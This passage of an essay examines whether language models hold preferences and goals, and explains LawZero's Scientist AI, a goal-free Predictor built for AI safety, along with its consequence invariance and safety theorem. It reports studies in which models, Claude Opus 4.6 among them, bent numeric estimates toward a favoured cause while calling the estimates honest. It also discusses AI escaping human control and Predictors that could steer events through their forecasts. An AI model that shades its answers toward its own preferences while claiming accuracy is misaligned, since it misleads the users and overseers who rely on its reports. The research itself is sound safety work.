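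However, a model can rank options coherently without preferring any of them. If it were repeatedly asked which of two cities was larger, its answers would also be consistent, and one could use them to calculate a number for each city. Similarly, the 500 utilities might record the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant ought to prefer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the ranking extends beyond choices between A and B, though in both cases the model is only answering questions.

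These preferences also depend on what the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. Rankings across broad categories of outcome mostly stayed the same, but exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and a change of that size could reduce the ten to about four.

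Changing the task affected the models' answers much more than rewording the question did. But a model writing a Reddit post may choose whatever suits the post, just as a novelist gives different opinions to different characters. Factual answers also changed with the task. When models compared countries, switching between two tasks had a significant effect in 31 per cent of tests on objective qualities, such as life expectancy, and in 40 per cent of tests on subjective ones, such as which country had "better vibes". So instability alone can't show that a model has no preferences, unless it also shows that the model has no beliefs about life expectancy.

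*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the consistency of a model's values depended on how researchers elicited them, and in which the model's stated preferences differed substantially from its choices.

### Do stated preferences affect anything else?

If a model really favours one outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. Then they asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked high in that model's preferences in one version and low in the other.

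A panel of other language models compared the entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have written better, because when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort, their entries won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with entries written without that urging.

This is good evidence that stated preferences have less influence than one might expect, but it doesn't show that they are meaningless. A translator may prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both. The models may also have given little weight to a promise from an imaginary sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman found that when winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor, even with refusals excluded. The models may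 have been counting the harmful outcome as worse, or reacting to words that developers had trained them to avoid.

Researchers can also test whether a model's stated preferences predict its moves in a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences jointly with the mistakes it makes in acting on them, which requires assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said were necessary. The paper compares predictions with choices in the final round, when the model has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would obtain for itself.

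Results have been more positive when the model can act directly on what it supposedly dislikes. *AI Wellbeing: Measuring and Improving the Functional Pleasure and Pain of AIs* (2026) reports that, when given the chance, models try to end experiences that score as bad for them. It also reports that different measures of what is good or bad for a model agree more closely in larger models.

### Measures of goal-directedness

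A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it makes too little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with the best that its abilities allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score with its abilities − random score)

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are unreliable. Suppose towers made from random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, a model that used its full measuring ability would average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16. The model scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. The researchers estimate the 17 by testing how accurately the model measures a block when that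 is its only task.

Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below the maximum. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task, and encouragement helped only a little. A low score may reflect trouble combining skills rather than too little concern for the goal, since a model could do well on each part of a task and still lose track of the whole. The measure also concerns goals that somebody gives the model, so a high score would show that the model treats achieving the given goal as better than failing, but not whether it has any other preferences.

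MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of goal-directedness that can be applied to any suspected goal. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome, on this measure, to the extent that one can predict its decisions by assuming it is pursuing that outcome. A mouse that always takes the shortest route to some cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the mouse's route doesn't reveal whether its goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that one can only measure how well a particular formal model fits a system.

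An experimenter can rule out some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with bread or feeding the mouse beforehand. Some questions might still be unanswerable. But a person who orders tea wants something, even though she may have no settled view about whether she wants tea in particular or just a hot drink.

### Changing the goal but not the forecast

These experiments on the mouse resemble the devaluation test for rats, and the same approach can help distinguish evaluation from prediction inside a machine. Suppose a robot is about to fetch coffee, with a 0.8 chance of success, and coffee is worth 1 to it. An engineer finds an internal signal of 0.8, which could represent either the chance of getting coffee or the expected value of trying. She can halve the chance by making the coffee machine unreliable, or halve how much coffee is worth to the robot.

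| What the signal represents | At first | Machine unreliable | Coffee worth half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting coffee | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Worth of coffee | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of trying | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

She could tell which kind of signal she had found by lowering the worth of coffee, which would reduce the expected value but not the chance of getting coffee. Making the machine unreliable wouldn't separate the two, because both would fall to 0.4. She would also need to change the signal itself to check that it affects what the robot does.

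One could similarly test the units that forecast success by asking a model to give a wrong answer to an easy sum. If the units represent the chance of a correct answer, their forecast should fall. If they represent the chance that the model will achieve its current goal, the forecast should stay high.

In a similar test, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (*Value Leakage*, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate and mentioned a bet. In one version, an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. In the other version, the causes were swapped. The true number was the same in both, so a model that only predicted that number should have given the same estimates.

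Most models gave estimates that leaned towards the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised it to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly called the estimate honest. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This contrasts with Zhou and Ackerman's result with the imaginary sponsor.

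It is less clear what the models were favouring. One Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted the good cause to get the money, so it may have been trying to please the user. That would still be evaluation, but of a different outcome. A model that shows no bias may have no preference between the causes, or it may be keeping its preferences out of its answers.

The bias could still come from a bare rule, if training taught the models to write a high number whenever a good cause appears next to the word "above". To test this, the user could repeat the bet with the same threshold and causes, but add that the money has already gone to the good cause and the estimate will make no difference. If the estimates were still biased in the same direction, the wording would probably be triggering a habit. If the bias disappeared, the model's estimates would depend on what it expected them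 to bring about.

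## Can a machine be built to understand the world without evaluating it?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a machine, which he calls Scientist AI, that predicts accurately and favours no outcome, so that a bet like the one on the giraffes' spots would not shift its estimates. The design tries to keep an agent's representation of the world and leave out its evaluative component. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the machine. Researchers were still building it in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

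### Three pillars of agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take. A kitchen scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Goal-directedness* is preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing one would prevent most such disasters. The system they propose, Scientist AI, is meant to be highly intelligent, to have no goals, and to do nothing except answer questions with probabilities.

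On one view, a goal is an arbitrary choice, because a system that has it could have had the opposite one. A chess program ranks winning above losing, but someone could use the same knowledge of chess to build a program that plays to lose. Knowledge is not arbitrary in this way, because the evidence favours one answer over its opposite.

Their test case is a classifier. Suppose one examines X-rays for tumours, and 40 per cent of the X-rays that look a certain way show a tumour. Training on likelihood gives the classifier a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer. If it reports a probability *p* of a tumour for these X-rays, its average penalty is

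−0.4 ln *p* − 0.6 ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.4. If the engineers double the weight on tumours, the 0.4 in the formula becomes 0.8, and the lowest penalty is at 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. The classifier now reports that a tumour is more likely than not.

Bengio and colleagues count the first classifier as free of goals because its training objective follows from the observations. The second has a preference, because nothing in the X-rays makes two the right weight instead of three or a half. The preference may be sensible, since missing a tumour is usually worse than a false alarm. But a doctor who knew about the doubling could work back from 0.57 to 0.4, so the two classifiers may contain the same information. The extra weight is left over from the engineers' evaluation, much like the position of the contact in the strip thermostat. One could therefore attribute the preference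 to the hospital and only a bias to the classifier.

### Learning from people without copying them

Much of what people know is in text, and people write text for their own purposes. A model that learns to continue their sentences may also learn to pursue their goals. LawZero's remedy is *contextualisation*, rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would tend to repeat the sentence. In the contextualised data, each copy becomes a true record that a certain source made this claim at a certain time. With more copies, the system learns more about people who believe in a flat Earth, but not that they are right. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go into the data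 as facts.

The system then has to explain the records. When someone makes a claim, one possible explanation is that the claim is true, and training makes the system give that explanation a probability. Another might be that the person wanted to annoy someone. The system treats goals the same way. If a robot in a story says that nobody must switch it off, the system has to explain that line rather than continue it.

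Users can then ask whether something is true, instead of what a person would say about it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs a probability of 0.05. The ideal output is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with broad beliefs that favour simple theories and updating them on all the data. Each question has only one such probability, so an ideal system couldn't choose its answer based on the effect it would have.

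The system's generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and its estimator, which LawZero also calls the Predictor, estimates their probability. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator might produce a self-serving argument that a drug is safe, but if one step has a probability of 0.1, that argument won't lead the estimator to assign the conclusion a high probability.

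### Training that ignores consequences

Rewarding accuracy could itself create a goal. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Similarly, an AI that learned to minimise its future errors might try to make the world more predictable.

The proposed safeguard is *consequence invariance*, which means that training may not reward or penalise the Predictor for what its answers bring about. This rules out training on users' approval or keeping whichever version of the system did best after release. Training must also be myopic, meaning that it scores only the accuracy of the present answer given a fixed set of data. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio added that training must not reward effects the system merely anticipates.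 The Predictor can still learn to forecast a flood, because training penalises wrong forecasts, not the flood itself.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a mathematical condition and illustrates it with a counter on a number line. The counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor publishes a probability from 0.25 to 0.75 that the counter will move right, that becomes the real probability. A Predictor that favoured the number 5 could publish 0.75 whenever the counter was below 5 and 0.25 whenever it was above. The counter would drift to 5 and stay near it, but every forecast would be correct, so requiring accuracy alone would not exclude this Predictor.

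The condition excludes the Predictor that favours 5. Left and right are interchangeable here, so swapping them must not affect the answers. The probability of moving right from 3 must equal the probability of moving left from −3, but this Predictor gives 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A Predictor that always pushed the counter back towards 0 would give 0.25 for both and pass, even though it would keep the counter near 0 much as a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They prove that the ideal posterior meets the condition, but they require only the training process to meet it, because a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided mistakes.

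### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose the system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the number is below 0.5, customers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it is 0.5 or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.9. Either 0.05 or 0.9 would be correct if published.

One idea in the 2025 paper was to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. That removes the system's opportunity to steer events through its predictions, but the predictions may be wrong in the real world, where people read them. For example, a traffic forecast that doesn't account for its effect on drivers could send them all down the same empty road and congest it.

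Fornasiere and colleagues propose a counterfactual question instead: if you were to output *q*, what would be the probability of the event? For the bank, the answer is 0.05 when *q* is 0.05, and 0.9 when *q* is 0.6 or 0.9. Each question has one correct answer, so the Predictor does not have to choose between answers. It must treat *q* as a number set by hand, which is no evidence about the bank's past. If it learned only that a forecast of 0.9 had appeared, it might infer that the bank was already in trouble. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

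A surrounding program, the Scaffold, then looks for a number that would still be correct after publication, but sometimes there isn't one. Suppose a forecast below 0.5 for a traffic jam attracts enough drivers to make the probability 0.8, and a forecast of 0.5 or higher keeps enough of them away to make it 0.1. To two decimal places, the Scaffold's most accurate option is 0.49, which is wrong by 0.31.

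For the bank there are two such numbers, and something has to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) places this problem in the Scaffold, not in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold choose the less harmful forecast, here 0.05, provided its criteria are explicit and open to audit. Choosing by harm is plainly an evaluation. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could instead ignore consequences, for instance by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. On a natural reading that is 0.9, since 0.05 is closer to certainty, so this neutral rule would probably ruin the bank.

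### What the formal argument proves

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even after a safety check, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

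Possible Predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's settings are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

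The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. The Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before the chatbot could seriously harm them all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

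This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale. The theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. One false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce thousands of them at once.

The argument for a small *C* is that nothing in training steers it towards dangerous Predictors. Accurate Predictors, like dangerous ones, are extremely rare among random Predictors, and training finds them only because it penalises errors. Consequence invariance ensures that no similar pressure leads training to dangerous Predictors, although they might happen to share some feature that training favours. Bengio and colleagues concede that neither *R* nor *C* can be computed directly in practice. Experiments could show that *R* is too large, but could not by themselves show that it is small.

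The argument also assumes that the starting beliefs and the data are neutral. The ideal Predictor is safe only if its posterior is accurate enough about the relevant dangers for the safety check to work. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or agents built around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

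Even if every assumption holds, the theorem limits only the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor with a mild preference, such as slightly favouring sunny weekends, would probably not be dangerous, so the theorem does not limit the chance of producing one.

### Is choosing what to predict already evaluation?

No finite system can answer every question equally well, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most. Bengio and colleagues themselves require training to give a minimum weight to questions about safety. They can reply that the weights make no difference to an ideal Predictor, because the posterior is the best answer to each question whatever its weight. But a real Predictor will fall short of the ideal, so the weights will affect where it is least accurate. Even so, training more on a question should make the answer more precise, whereas doubling the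 weight on tumours makes the answer too high.

The generator also has to be selective. It can't consider every hypothesis, so it proposes the few that seem most likely to help. Ranking hypotheses to decide what to do next is evaluation in the broad sense, but the generator ranks them by how much each would improve an answer, not by whether the bank should survive. The system also lacks a human scientist's curiosity. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages over them and has no drive to run an experiment to decide between them.

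### Predicting an agent and becoming one

Someone could ask the system what an expert chemist would do next to make a drug, carry out that step, report the result and ask again. The person and the system together would then act like the chemist. Bengio and colleagues warned of this in 2025, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of the system should refuse questions about how agents would behave.

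The Predictor needn't share the goals of the agents it predicts, just as a homeowner can work out how a burglar would break in without wanting to steal anything. But once somebody carries out each prediction of what the imaginary chemist would do, the chemist's goal starts to determine what happens, even if the Predictor is indifferent to it.

A program can also supply a goal without mentioning any agent. Suppose a bank can issue a statement, borrow money or do nothing, and the Predictor puts the bank's probability of failure after each at 0.08, 0.03 and 0.05. A program that picks the option with the lowest number will borrow. If a rival who has bet against the bank changes one word of the code so that the program picks the highest, it will issue the statement, even though the forecasts are the same.

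LawZero doesn't regard this as a flaw, because it wants any agency to be in code that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an external scaffold that receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor forecasts their consequences. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the Predictor a "non-agentic foundation" for a larger system. This arrangement is a version of the divided agency that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe, with a machine as the consultant.

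The safety check divides the work in the same way. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. The 30 per cent is only a forecast. It leads the Scaffold to withhold the answer because the designers decided what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. When an audience member asked Bengio where such a judge would get its values, he replied that people should set the limits, preferably democratically.

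### Evaluation outside the Predictor

The system as a whole therefore still evaluates, because the design only moves evaluation into the Scaffold. LawZero says a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs. The Scaffold cares in this minimal sense, because it withholds answers that would do harm.

The Predictor is a better candidate for understanding without evaluation. The bank and the rival who bet against it need exactly the same forecasts, so knowing what would happen doesn't seem to require wanting any of it to happen. Bengio compares the Predictor to a simulator of the laws of physics, which has no preference about where the planets go. The comparison fits the generator less well, since a simulator doesn't have to select which hypotheses are worth considering.

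But a Predictor of this kind, which does without evaluation, would not be an agent. It would answer when asked, but it would never choose an answer for its effects. It resembles the indifferent being at the crossroads, except that nobody asks it to choose a road. Only a definition like Davoody Beni's, which leaves out evaluation, might still count it as an agent.

Whether anyone can train such a Predictor is an empirical question. Experimenters could test one with bets like the one on the giraffes' spots. They would also need cases like the counter, where several forecasts would each come true, because the Predictor's choice among them could reveal a preference even if all its forecasts were correct.
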